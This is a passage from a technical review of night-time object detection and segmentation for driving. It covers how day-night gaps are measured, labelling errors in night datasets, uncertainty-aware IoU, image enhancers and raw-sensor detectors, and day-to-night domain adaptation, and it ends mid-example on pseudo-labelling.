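Some studies report improvements at night without a daytime comparison. Tian, Ghaffar and Li, for example, modified YOLO11n and reported gains of 12.4% in recall and 10.4% in mAP50 on NightCity, a set of night street scenes. Targeted changes to a network can evidently help, but it is unclear how much of the day-night gap these changes closed.

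### What a day-night gap measures

A gap between day and night scores measures the effect of darkness only if the two test sets are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. Traffic is one difference. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) required at least 200 images and 500 people for each type of BDD100K scene in its pedestrian test. City streets met this minimum both by day and at night, residential streets only by day, and highways at neither time. A night pedestrian score from BDD100K therefore mostly describes busy city streets, which tend to have lamps, and is weak evidence of how well a detector finds a lone pedestrian on an unlit road.

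Object size can hide part of the effect of darkness. In *A Study on Data Selection*, the YOLOv5s detector trained on equal numbers of day and night images had almost the same overall AP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%) by day and at night, but the two scores differed more within every size group.

| Object size | Day | Night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
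| Medium | 0.444 | 0.401 | 0.043 |
| Large | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.070 |
| All | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.009 |

If both test sets had the same mix of object sizes, the overall difference should be between 0.023 and 0.070. The actual difference is much smaller, most likely because the night set has a larger share of big, nearby objects, which are easier to detect. AP is not a simple average over sizes, so it is uncertain how much this affects the result. The scores are also somewhat odd, because this detector had fewer night training images than one whose training set was 70% night, yet its night AP50 was 0.10 higher.

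Poor labels could produce such a shift in sizes. Suppose a set of night images contains 100 pedestrians, but the annotators can make out only 80. If a detector finds 56 of those 80 and none of the other 20, its measured recall is 0.70, but its true recall is 0.56. If it also found one of the other 20, that would count as a false detection. Missing labels therefore hide the worst failures and lower the score of a detector that finds pedestrians the annotators missed.

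Day and night tests can also cover different object classes. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, reports that PETR, a camera-based 3D object detector, scored an mAP of 0.37 by day and 0.33 at night. But the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because it has too few labelled examples of them, and *WorkIng* warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. The night score also doesn't measure how well PETR detects pedestrians, the people for whom night performance matters most.

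Such differences can change a score more than darkness does. Pavlitska and colleagues also tested YOLOv7x on BDD100K images with no recorded time of day. It scored 0.788 on them, 0.18 higher than on day images. That difference is five times the day-night gap that remained after joint training. The images with no recorded time were probably easier because they contained fewer objects. Two detectors agreed on about 8 objects per image, half as many as in the day images.

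### Segmenters and the dark sky

Segmenters face a similar problem, and must also label the large dark areas that contain no objects. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published 4,006 labelled driving images from Switzerland, split about equally between night, fog, rain and snow. They tested segmenters trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes in normal weather. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, had an mIoU of 0.50 in rain, 0.46 in fog and 0.42 in snow, but only 0.25 at night.

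Much of that deficit had little to do with darkness. The same network reached 0.46 at night after training on ACDC's daytime rain images and no night images. Training on night images raised this to 0.59. About three fifths of the total improvement therefore came from daytime images, presumably because they came from the same camera and similar roads. Wet streets may also have helped, since they share dark surfaces and reflections with night scenes.

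Night remained the hardest condition even with suitable training. HRNet, the best of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on all conditions together, scored 0.65 at night and 0.75 to 0.78 in the other conditions. These networks are now old, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the exact scores. The next table gives the IoU of DeepLabv3+ for selected classes when trained separately on each condition.

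| Class | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.919 |
| Person | 0.674 | 0.535 | 0.708 | 0.782 |
| Building | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.939 | 0.901 |
| Vegetation | 0.761 | 0.877 | 0.942 | 0.920 |
| Sky | 0.842 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Traffic sign | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.759 | 0.745 |
| Truck | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.617 |

The road scores best at night, probably because headlamps and street lamps both point at it. Sky, vegetation and buildings do worse because they are usually dark. The low truck score accounts for about a quarter of the mIoU gap between night and snow, since mIoU weights all 19 classes equally. That score may be low simply because trucks were rare in the night images.

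A segmenter trained in daylight has learned that sky is the bright area at the top of the picture. At night that area is black, and so are the buildings beneath it. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) introduced Dark Zurich, a set of night scenes, and is also known for a training method that adapts segmenters to night. Three earlier adaptation methods scored an IoU of 0.02 or less for sky on Dark Zurich's test images. The 0.84 in the table comes from a different set of images, but it suggests that this error is mainly due to missing data. Even where the pixels in a black sky contain almost no information, their position and the street lamps and windows below them are useful clues.

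Human annotators also mistake night sky for buildings. The Dark Zurich team inspected the 345 night images with segmentation labels in BDD100K and found severe errors in about 70% of them, often sky labelled as building. On such images, a segmenter that correctly recognised the sky would score lower than one that repeated the error. Only 87 of the images had no obvious errors, and later work such as *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tests on those alone. With so few images, a small difference between two methods could easily be due to chance.

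A difference in mIoU at night can come from confusing sky with a building, which rarely matters for driving, or from the more serious error of confusing a pedestrian with a wall. The scores for individual classes are therefore more useful for judging safety. ACDC's night images are somewhat cleaner than a production camera's because Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night, which avoided glare from the glass.

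### Pixels that people cannot label

To label dark areas reliably, the Dark Zurich annotators first marked the parts of each night image they could identify with certainty and classed the rest as "invalid", meaning unreadable from that image alone. They then used a daytime picture taken from nearly the same position to label as much of the invalid area as they could. Of the 367 million labelled pixels, 90 million, or about a quarter, were unreadable at night.

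The daytime picture shows the buildings and the kerb, but not a pedestrian who was there only at night. ACDC's annotators could also use the night video, where a light might have shone on the pedestrian a moment earlier. Pixels that remain unclear after both steps do not count in either dataset's scores.

Ordinary IoU requires a segmenter to name a class even for pixels that no person could read. Uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) also lets it answer "invalid", which it does wherever its confidence is below a chosen threshold. For each class,

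$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}.$$

$TP$ counts the pixels of the class that the segmenter labels correctly, $FN$ counts those it assigns to another class, and $FP$ counts the pixels of other classes that it assigns to this one. $TI$ (true invalid) counts pixels of the class that the segmenter labels invalid and that people could not identify either. $FI$ (false invalid) counts those it labels invalid although people could identify them. If the segmenter labels no pixels invalid, UIoU equals IoU.

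Suppose a building covers 1,000 pixels, of which people can read 600. The segmenter labels 700 of the 1,000 correctly and wrongly assigns 100 other pixels to the building, so its IoU is 700/1,100, or 0.64. With a confidence threshold, it marks 300 of the unreadable pixels and 50 of the readable ones as invalid. Of the building's 1,000 pixels, 575 now have correct labels, 75 have wrong labels, 300 are true invalids and 50 are false invalids. UIoU counts true invalids as correct, so the segmenter's UIoU is 875/1,100, or 0.80.

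Answering "invalid" everywhere would lower the score to 0.40, because UIoU penalizes a false "invalid" as much as a wrong label. But UIoU also gives "invalid" the same credit as the correct class, even though the correct class is more useful to a car. A car could slow down for an unreadable patch on the road ahead, but it could not detect whether someone was standing there.

### Confidence in the dark

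UIoU can improve on IoU only if a segmenter's confidence falls where the image is unreadable. Most segmenters end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into shares that add up to 1. The largest share serves as the confidence. It is high whenever one class scores well above the rest, even if the network was trained on nothing like the image.

Sakaridis and colleagues averaged UIoU over the whole range of thresholds. At night, DeepLabv3+ scored 0.592 with its confidence set to 100% everywhere and 0.591 with its softmax confidence. When they replaced its confidence with the human record of which pixels were unreadable, the score rose to 0.671, a larger gain than in fog, rain or snow. They also trained a network to recognise unreadable areas from that record, but it scored 0.520 across all conditions, slightly below the 0.530 for constant confidence.

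The Dark Zurich results are a little more favourable. For all four segmenters tested, the best UIoU was 2 to 3 points higher than the IoU, so confidence was generally lower in the unreadable areas. The two findings are compatible because Dark Zurich's figure is for the best threshold, while ACDC's average includes high thresholds that also discard many readable pixels. Softmax confidence therefore gives some warning of unreadable areas, but a carmaker would have to choose a suitable threshold in advance, and the best one may vary with the road and the lighting.

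Detectors have a more basic problem because they attach confidence only to the boxes they return. In one test described earlier, YOLOv5's confidence in a vehicle was far lower at night, which could in principle serve as a warning. But if a detector returns no box for a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road, whereas a segmenter at least has to give every pixel a label and a confidence.

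### Why a darkened daytime picture is not night

Labelled daytime images are plentiful, but darkening them produces night images with too little noise. In the earlier example, a pedestrian's coat gives 14,000 electrons per pixel by day, with a random error of about 118. Dividing the image by 1,000 reduces the signal to 14 and the error to 0.12. A real night pixel with 14 electrons and a read noise of 3 has an error of 4.8, about 40 times as large. The coat would therefore stand out from the hedge as clearly in the darkened image as it does by day.

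A darkened daytime picture would also have light in the wrong places. Darkening dims near and far pedestrians by the same factor, whereas headlamps give a pedestrian at 100 m about an eleventh of the light they give one at 30 m. The sky is usually brighter than the buildings by day and stays brighter when the picture is darkened, but on an unlit road at night it can be the darkest part of the scene. A darkened picture has no lit headlamps, glare or reflections on wet asphalt unless they were already there by day, and it keeps the sharpness of a short daytime exposure.

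Images darkened without added noise are too easy for detectors to stand in for real night images, but adding realistic noise can make them too hard. Feng and Zhou's simulation, described earlier, included such noise, and their detector did much worse on the simulated frames than on real night frames of similar darkness, probably because the real ones had lamps and longer exposures.

Generative image models can add lamps and glare to a daytime picture, sometimes where they don't belong. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) reports that such models often invent lights in the background of BDD100K images. The labels still describe the original scene, so a detector may learn from lights that correspond to no real object. Training on images from some of these methods left a detector worse at night than training on real daytime images alone. In the EuroCity Persons study, only one of the methods tested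 reduced the miss rate without real night images. The study concludes that a generated picture must preserve the details a detector needs as well as look convincingly like night.

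## Brightening images and using raw sensor data

Detectors perform poorly at night partly because most of them were trained on bright, clean images. Instead of retraining the detector, engineers can brighten its input images until they resemble daylight, or bypass the ISP and give the detector the sensor's raw data. Like gain, brightening can't recover light that the camera failed to collect, but it can make faint contrast easier for a network to use.

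### What each design learns to minimise

During training, a network adjusts itself to lower a number called the loss, so the choice of loss determines what the network becomes good at. The simplest design puts a finished enhancer, a network that brightens dark pictures, in front of a finished detector. Developers often train the enhancer on pairs of dark and bright pictures of the same scene. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the enhanced value of pixel $i$, $y_i$ is its value in the bright picture and $n$ is the number of pixels, a typical loss is the mean squared error:

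$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Enhancers trained without paired dark and bright images use losses based on general image qualities, such as moderate brightness and balanced colour. Neither this method nor training on pairs uses the detector's mistakes to adjust the enhancer.

Joint training connects the two networks, so that errors in detection also adjust the enhancer. The loss is a weighted sum,

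$$L = \alpha L_{\text{det}} + \beta L_{\text{enh}},$$

in which $L_{\text{det}}$ penalises wrong classes and misplaced boxes, $L_{\text{enh}}$ keeps the brightening plausible, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. If an uglier picture helps the detector find a cyclist, the detection term can now outweigh the enhancement term.

A raw-data detector skips the usual ISP and can also be trained without the enhancement term. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detector's first layer with a small module that reads raw data. It trains the module and detector together on the detection loss $L_{\text{det}}$ alone, so the network's intermediate outputs don't have to look like photographs.

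### Why a better picture may not help

A pixel loss gives every pixel the same weight. In a 1,920 by 1,080 image, a pedestrian 60 m away might cover 970 pixels, or 0.05% of the total. If the enhancer replaces her with hedge that is 20 levels brighter than her coat, the mean squared error rises by 0.19. It rises by 0.5 if the enhancer makes the sky, which fills half the image, one level too bright. Training on this loss therefore puts more weight on correcting the slight error in the sky than on keeping the pedestrian visible.

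Squared error also favors in-between values. Suppose a noisy dark patch is equally likely to be a coat with a daytime value of 60 or a hedge with a value of 100. If the enhancer picks either value, it is off by 40 levels half the time, for an average squared error of 800. If it picks 80, it is always off by 20 levels, for an error of only 400. An enhancer trained on squared error therefore learns to pick the middle value, which softens the outline. A generative enhancer can avoid the blur by sharply drawing one plausible version, but that version may show a hedge where a pedestrian stood.

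Viewers may like either result because the picture as a whole is brighter and more natural. A detector may also misread an enhancer's smoothed textures and amplified noise if it never trained on them, even where the object's outline has survived.

### The same roads by day and at night

Researchers testing an enhancer on driving images ideally need day and night pictures of the same scene from the same spot. The day and night pictures in Dark Zurich match only to within metres, and the traffic in them differs. *DarkDriving* provides much more closely matched pairs from a closed 69-acre (28-hectare) test field at Chang'an University in China. A person drove each route at about 9 mph (14 km/h). The car then repeated it by itself, by day and at night, tracking its position by matching lidar readings to a precise map.

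Day and night drives produced over 60,000 images. Software paired day and night images taken within 5 cm of each other, which gave 13,811 pairs. Reviewers removed pairs with larger alignment errors or with traffic that appeared in only one image, leaving 9,538 pairs in the final dataset. These cover six types of road and 12 lighting conditions, which combine street lamps on one side, both sides or neither side with other cars' low beams, high beams or tail lamps.

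The team used six enhancers to process images before passing them to YOLOv11. CLIP-LIT and EnlightenGAN trained without image pairs, while the other four trained on pairs from the field. One version of the detector trained only on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other also trained on the field's daytime pictures. The table gives AP50 for cars at night and, where the team reported it, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR expresses the mean squared error in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match to the daytime picture.

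| Input to the detector | PSNR | AP50, COCO only | AP50, also trained on the field by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night picture, unchanged | 6.58 | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | not reported | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| EnlightenGAN | not reported | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LLFormer | 22.95 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 23.66 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Light the Night | not reported | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.55 | 0.363 | 0.550 |

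Retinexformer reduced the typical pixel error from about 120 to 17 on a 256-level brightness scale, but the COCO-trained detector's AP50 fell by 45%. Only SNR-Aware raised AP50 compared with the unchanged night pictures, by 0.047. Its gain was 0.009 on the stricter average over several overlap thresholds, so many of the extra detections probably had loosely fitting boxes.

Other measures of picture quality were no better at predicting detection performance. LPIPS, which compares pictures by the features that a neural network extracts from them, ranked SNR-Aware well ahead of Retinexformer. But it ranked the unchanged night pictures last, although the detector did better on them than on Retinexformer's output. ControlNet, a generative method left out of the detection test, scored highest on three of four measures that judge a picture without a daytime reference. Its PSNR was only 13.17, which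 *DarkDriving* links to invented content.

Image size may explain part of the losses. In the picture-quality test, the team shrank the pictures from 2,448 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512 before enhancing them. If the detector received the original night pictures at full size, distant cars would have been harder to detect in the smaller, enhanced versions. SNR-Aware would have had the same disadvantage, but it still raised the score.

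### How far the DarkDriving result carries

The rise from 0.166 to 0.550 is the largest gain from enhancement in this comparison, but it starts from a detector that extra daytime training had made worse at night. The COCO-only detector scored 0.316 on the same unenhanced images, so the gain over the better starting point is 0.234. The obvious alternative to enhancement is to fine-tune the detector on the dataset's labelled night images. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the enhancer adds anything that night training would not.

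The enhancer also had an advantage it would not have on a new road. The team split each day-night sequence at random into training and test pictures. At 9 mph and 6 frames a second, the car moved about 0.7 m between night frames, so many test pictures probably have a training picture taken a few metres away. The other cars were parked in the same places day and night. SNR-Aware could therefore learn what the field and its parked cars looked like, and the fine-tuned detector had trained on the same scenery.

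The annotators labelled only cars, so the scores don't cover pedestrians or cyclists. The low speed avoided motion blur, and the team lowered the night frame rate to 6 frames a second to allow longer exposures. Each exposure could last up to 167 ms, five times the limit at 30 frames a second. An ordinary driving camera filming the same field at 50 km/h would have produced darker or more blurred pictures.

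A second test used nuScenes, a dataset recorded on public roads, and two detectors that estimate each object's position in three dimensions, both trained on daytime data. On unenhanced night data, the camera-only detector, BEVDepth, scored an AP of 0.134, and CRN, which combines cameras with radar, scored 0.435. The team enhanced only the front camera's images and left the other five views unchanged.

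| Front camera's picture | BEVDepth, cameras only | CRN, cameras and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.134 | 0.435 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.138 | 0.436 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.148 | 0.481 |
| Light the Night | 0.176 | 0.485 |

SNR-Aware was trained first on DarkDriving and then on nuScenes daytime images paired with artificially darkened copies, so its gain does not come from test-field data alone. Light the Night, a 2024 enhancer based on a diffusion model, was trained on nuScenes itself. It gave the highest AP with both detectors but increased BEVDepth's average heading error from 55 to 63 degrees. The gap between the two detectors was about six times the largest gain from enhancement. The detectors differ in more than radar, so the comparison does not isolate radar's contribution.

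### Training the enhancer with the detector

Hashmi, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *TorchAdapt*, replace the comparison of pixels with a comparison of features. They take a well-lit photograph and darken a copy of it. A small enhancer processes both versions, and a frozen image-recognition network converts the results and the untouched original into lists of numbers. If $z_1$ is the list for the processed bright version, $z_2$ the list for the processed dark version and $y$ the list for the original, the loss is

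$$L = (1 - \cos(z_1, y)) + (1 - \cos(z_2, y)).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional, so the loss is zero when the frozen network responds to all three pictures in the same way. The $z_2$ term trains the enhancer to correct dark pictures, and the $z_1$ term penalizes it for degrading bright ones. A car needs both because the same software must work in daylight, on lit streets and in darkness. On a mixture of dark and well-lit photographs, four ready-made enhancers lowered the mAP50 of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.624 to between 0.524 and 0.579, while TorchAdapt raised it to 0.640.

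After this first stage, Hashmi and colleagues placed the enhancer in front of a detector and trained the two together. They did the same with two of the ready-made enhancers, Zero-DCE and SCI. This separates the effect of joint training from that of their own design. They tested on ExDark, a set of everyday photographs taken in the dark.

| Enhancer in front of YOLOv3 | mAP50, enhancer fixed | mAP50, trained with the detector |
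|---|---|---|
| None | 0.788 | |
| Zero-DCE | 0.762 | 0.791 |
| SCI | 0.755 | 0.792 |
| TorchAdapt | not tested | 0.801 |

In the detection tests, which included no driving images, joint training turned a loss into a small gain for both older enhancers, and TorchAdapt added about 0.01 more. For segmentation of ACDC's night driving images, DeepLabv3+ scored an mIoU of 0.496 without an enhancer. Joint training raised its score with Zero-DCE from 0.425 to 0.447 and with SCI from 0.421 to 0.435, so both enhancers still made segmentation worse. With TorchAdapt it scored 0.508, but a gain of 0.012 on 106 test images is weak evidence.

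Realistic darkness mattered little in the first training stage. Darkening daytime images with a simple brightness curve gave slightly better detection (0.801) than darkening them by simulating the camera's processing (0.794). Darkened daytime images lack the noise of real night images, but the second stage used real dark images, which could have compensated for the missing noise.

*WTEFNet* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concerns driver assistance more directly. Its model was trained and tested on driving images, and all the test images were dark. The model's enhancer treats each pixel as the product of the surface's own brightness and the light falling on it. It estimates the light and divides by it, so a pixel with a value of 10 under an estimated light level of 0.1 becomes 100. The division also multiplies that pixel's noise by ten.

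WTEFNet applies a wavelet transform to deal with the noise. The simplest version converts each 2-by-2 block of pixels into one average and three differences. Averaging reduces random noise, while the differences preserve edges. A second round repeats the process on the averages. The network processes the averages and differences separately, then recombines them at full size.

The enhancement part of the loss keeps the estimated light close to the input picture and smooth except across edges. Wu and colleagues weight the detection part in an unusual way, multiplying it by a confidence map that is 1 in moderately lit areas and lower in very dark and very bright ones. This could steady training by reducing the influence of unreadable areas, but it also means that missing a pedestrian in the darkest part of the picture counts for less, even though help is most needed there.

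The next table gives AP50 for YOLOv10 on real night images. GSN is the team's own dataset of 2,031 images from Guangzhou and Shanghai.

| Night images | YOLOv10 alone | With WTEFNet |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.433 | 0.489 |
| nuScenes | 0.363 | 0.416 |
| GSN, dry | 0.478 | 0.533 |
| GSN, rain | 0.405 | 0.458 |

The gain is about 0.055 everywhere, and most of it seems to come from the wavelet stage rather than from brightening. Without the wavelet stage, the BDD100K score was 0.451. Adding it raised AP from 0.118 to 0.175 for small objects, but only from 0.375 to 0.388 for large ones. This fits the earlier noise calculations for small objects. But the wavelet stage also makes the network bigger, and a plain detector with as many extra layers might have improved too.

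Retinexformer almost halved AP50 in the DarkDriving test but raised YOLOv10's score on BDD100K from 0.433 to 0.451. The difference is probably due to how the detectors were trained. Wu and colleagues trained detectors on each driving dataset, whereas *DarkDriving* used a COCO-trained detector that had not been adapted to the enhancer's output. An enhancer's score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the detector was trained.

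### Detectors that read raw data

Raw values are proportional to the light that reached the sensor, and they have more brightness levels than a processed image. *Dark-ISP* (2025), a low-light design, uses raw data because it preserves the scene's brightness and noise characteristics, which an ordinary image signal processor (ISP) alters.

An ordinary detector usually performs worse when given raw values. If a headlamp is a million times brighter than a coat and its value is 1, the coat's value is 0.000001 and a slightly brighter hedge's is 0.0000014. A network trained on ordinary pictures treats both as black. In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a tone curve for each picture from its brightness distribution, then adjust colours region by region. These steps do part of the ISP's processing, but how they adjust the picture is learned by training them with the detector.

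On ROD, a set of 24-bit images from Sony's IMX490 sensor, a detector built on ResNet-50, a common network, reached an AP50 of 0.304 on unadapted raw data, 0.418 on ordinary ISP pictures and 0.554 with RAWild. With a newer network, a Swin Transformer, it reached 0.489 on the ISP pictures and 0.519 with RAWild, so RAWild's advantage over the ISP shrank from about 0.14 to 0.03. On LOD, a set of low-light photographs, the Swin version gained almost nothing, scoring 0.699 against 0.698. A better network can apparently get much of the same benefit from ordinary pictures.

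Green pixels usually give higher values than red and blue ones, so they retain more detail in dark areas but saturate sooner near lamps. ILLRAW therefore extracts one set of features guided by green and another guided by red and blue, then weights them by local brightness. In a step-by-step test across all lighting conditions, these two sets of features provided most of the improvement, raising mAP from 0.168 to 0.220. Adding the brightness map to the final design contributed only 0.005.

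Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, replace the ISP with TA-ISP, a module with only about 3,000 adjustable numbers. It sets the brightness of each colour, emphasises informative areas and brightens different regions by different amounts. On ROD's night images it did far better than MW-ISPNet, a network with 9 million adjustable numbers that scored an AP of only 0.159 after joint training. Simply filling in the missing colours gave an AP of 0.545. Joint training evidently does not guarantee that a large image-processing network will suit the detector.

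The table lists these systems. Their evaluations used different scores, images and computers, so each result is comparable only with its own baseline.

| System | Test images | Score without and with the system | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchAdapt | Everyday dark photographs; driving images only for segmentation | AP50 0.788 and 0.801 | adds 1.8 ms to 21.9 ms |
| WTEFNet | Night driving images, BDD100K | AP50 0.433 and 0.489 | 33 ms per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin |
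| ILLRAW | Low-light images from AODRaw, not a driving dataset | AP 0.161 and 0.209 | 26.2 ms instead of 24.5 ms on an RTX 3090 |
| TA-ISP | Night images from ROD | AP 0.545 and 0.597 | 26 ms per 3,840 by 2,160 image, before detection |

TorchAdapt adds a negligible delay, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5 cm. Processing every camera frame in time is harder. WTEFNet processes 30.4 frames a second on the Jetson, a low-power computer, which is barely enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second and leaves no time on that chip for other tasks. With Retinexformer as the enhancer, the same computer processed only 11.7 frames a second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel 2.4 m between results.

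ILLRAW also improved detection in normal light, where its AP rose from 0.210 to 0.267, slightly more than in low light. TA-ISP gained more at night (0.052) than by day (0.019), but it was compared with raw data that had the missing colours filled in, rather than with the output of a full ISP. The strongest evidence for improved detection on night driving images therefore comes from WTEFNet, which works on ordinary images.

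A detector trained on raw data also depends on its particular camera. An ISP converts every sensor's output to a similar colour scale, while raw values vary with the sensor's colour filters, exposure and bit depth. Liu and colleagues altered the colour of the light, the exposure and the bit depth in raw test images, and accuracy dropped sharply as each moved away from the training conditions. Training on several sensors helped their design reach an AP50 of 0.353 on a mixed set of 10- to 24-bit images, compared with 0.254 for unadapted raw data. A carmaker that changes its camera might still have to collect and label new raw images, because the large collections of ordinary driving images lack the data that the ISP discarded.

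## Adapting day-trained models to night

A car can record thousands of night images in one evening, but people need far longer to label them. Day-to-night adaptation is meant to avoid most of that work by training a detector or segmenter on labelled day images and unlabelled night images. The network learns to recognise objects from the day images and uses the night images to learn how darkness changes their appearance.

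### Why night labels are scarce

Labelling every pixel in an image is slow. For the ACDC driving images, Sakaridis and colleagues report an average of 3.3 hours per image. At that rate, the 1,006 night images alone took about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The resulting labels can still be uncertain. When two people separately labelled 20 of Dark Zurich's night images, with daytime views of the same places to help them, 93.5% of the labelled pixels matched.

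Boxes are much quicker to draw than pixel labels, so the shortage of night labels mostly affects segmenters. About 40% of BDD100K's images with boxes show night scenes, but only 3% of its images with pixel labels do. Researchers who test adapted detectors on BDD100K therefore hide night labels that already exist. The experiment is somewhat artificial, but it allows a direct comparison with a detector trained on those labels. A carmaker with a new camera, or one entering a new country, may have no night labels.

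### The task and its yardstick

The network receives labelled day images and unlabelled night images, and researchers then test it on labelled night images it has never seen. Two other networks of the same design provide the scale. One trains only on labelled day images and scores $D$ at night, and the other trains on labelled night images and scores $N$. If the adapted network scores $A$, it has recovered this share of the gap:

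$$\frac{A - D}{N - D}.$$

A network can exceed $N$, although papers often call it the upper bound. In the BDD100K tests described earlier, detectors trained on day and night labels together beat those trained on night labels alone by 0.023 to 0.040. An adapted detector also trains on day labels, so it can exceed $N$ even if it learns less from the night images than it would have with their labels.

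### Translating day images to night

The first method makes night images out of labelled day images. In CycleGAN, a widely used translator, a network called the generator, $G$, turns a day image $x$ into a night-like one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real night images, and the generator learns to fool it. A third network, $F$, translates the result back to day, and the training penalises any difference from the original:

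$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert.$$

The detector then trains on $G(x)$ with the boxes from $x$. The cycle loss should keep objects in place, but it's a weak safeguard because the loss is still zero if $G$ adds a traffic light to a dark wall and $F$ removes it.

The discriminator rewards invented lights because real night images contain many lights. *Bridging Day and Night* compares ten earlier day-to-night translation methods on BDD100K, using AP averaged over several overlap thresholds. A detector trained on day images alone scored 0.138 at night. Adding CycleGAN's images lowered this to 0.132, and five of the ten methods had a similar or worse effect. All ten lowered AP for traffic lights, from 0.083 to between 0.035 and 0.065. An invented light has no bounding box, so the detector learns to treat things that look like traffic lights as background.

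The paper's translator has a discriminator that also detects objects outside the labelled boxes, and training penalises the generator for each one. A further loss makes those spots look less like real night objects. Together these raised the detector's AP from 0.141 to 0.174, close to the 0.179 of a detector trained on labelled night images. This is good evidence that invented objects had caused much of the damage to the detector's accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the method helps with adaptation, because the translator learns what night objects look like from the boxes on the night training images, and anyone who has those boxes can train the detector on them directly.

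Translation has worked better for segmenters. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) used CycleGAN to restyle the labelled daytime images of Cityscapes after night images from Zurich. Training on the restyled images alone raised the mIoU of RefineNet, a segmenter, from 0.285 to 0.371 on Dark Zurich. In later work by the same team, the score rose to 0.402 when the translator was trained on whole images instead of small crops, so that it could learn the overall pattern of a lit road under a black sky. Segmenters may benefit more because many of their night errors concern sky and buildings, where a few false lamps added in translation spoil only a few pixels. Translating the night test images into day instead cut the unadapted segmenter's score to 0.072, lower than any of the brightening methods did.

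FDA, a simpler translator, uses a Fourier transform to replace the coarse pattern of brightness and colour in a day image with that of a night image, so it can't add new objects. Sakaridis and colleagues tested seven unsupervised methods on ACDC's night images. FDA did best, raising the mIoU of DeepLabv2, another segmenter, from 0.301 to 0.371, while three of the others made the segmenter worse.

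### Aligning features with an adversarial loss

The second method changes the network's features rather than the images. Features are the numbers that the network's early layers compute from an image and its later layers use to make predictions. If night features resemble day features, later layers trained on day labels should work for both.

A domain classifier estimates the probability $q$ that a set of features comes from a night image. Its loss, for a day image $s$ and a night image $t$, is

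$$L_{\text{dom}} = -\log q(t) - \log(1 - q(s)).$$

The classifier learns to lower this loss, while the early layers learn to raise it and still do well on the labelled day images. The early layers therefore minimise $L_{\text{sup}} - \lambda L_{\text{dom}}$, where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary loss on the day labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training has succeeded when the classifier does no better than chance.

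But features can match overall without matching class by class. The features of a black sky may come to resemble those of a dark building, causing the classifier to mislabel the sky. On Dark Zurich, the adversarial methods ADVENT and BDL raised DeepLabv2's mIoU from 0.288 to only 0.297 and 0.308, respectively. As mentioned earlier, both almost never recognised the night sky.

Alignment can also remove useful evidence, such as a pair of tail lamps or two lit shins below a dark coat. These cues reveal that the image shows night, so the adversarial loss pushes the early layers to ignore them. Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *2PCNet*, suspect this effect in their own detector, whose AP on BDD100K fell from 0.464 to 0.445 when they added a domain classifier. In their comparison, DA Faster R-CNN, a detector built around such classifiers, scored 0.413, against 0.411 without adaptation.

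Pairing day and night images of the same place makes wrong matches less likely. DANNet uses such pairs from Dark Zurich and, according to *MULTIAQUA* (2025), applies a relighting network to bring the features of the day and night images closer together. DANNet scored 0.476 on ACDC's night images, the highest of any segmenter trained without ACDC's labels.

### A teacher that labels images for a student

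In the third method, a network labels the night images itself. The method uses two copies of one detector, called the teacher and the student. Kennerley and colleagues chose the values below.

1. The student trains on labelled day images for 50,000 steps, and the teacher starts as a copy of it.
2. The teacher processes an unlabelled night image and returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence.
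3. Boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8 become pseudo-labels. The others are discarded.
4. The student trains on a batch of day images with human labels and night images with pseudo-labels. Its loss is $L = L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda L_{\text{unsup}}$, where $L_{\text{unsup}}$ is the loss on the night images and $\lambda = 0.3$.
5. The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta_S$:

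$$\theta_T \leftarrow 0.9996\,\theta_T + 0.0004\,\theta_S.$$

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The last step makes the teacher's weights a moving average of the student's past weights. The old weights' share of this average takes about 1,700 steps to fall by half, so one bad batch hardly affects the pseudo-labels, but a mistake that the student repeats for thousands of steps does affect them.

### How a missed pedestrian becomes background

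Suppose one of the night images shows a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit stretch of road. The teacher, trained on daytime images, gives the region around her a probability of 0.35 for "person" and 0.65 for "background". Since 0.35 is below the threshold, she gets no pseudo-label.

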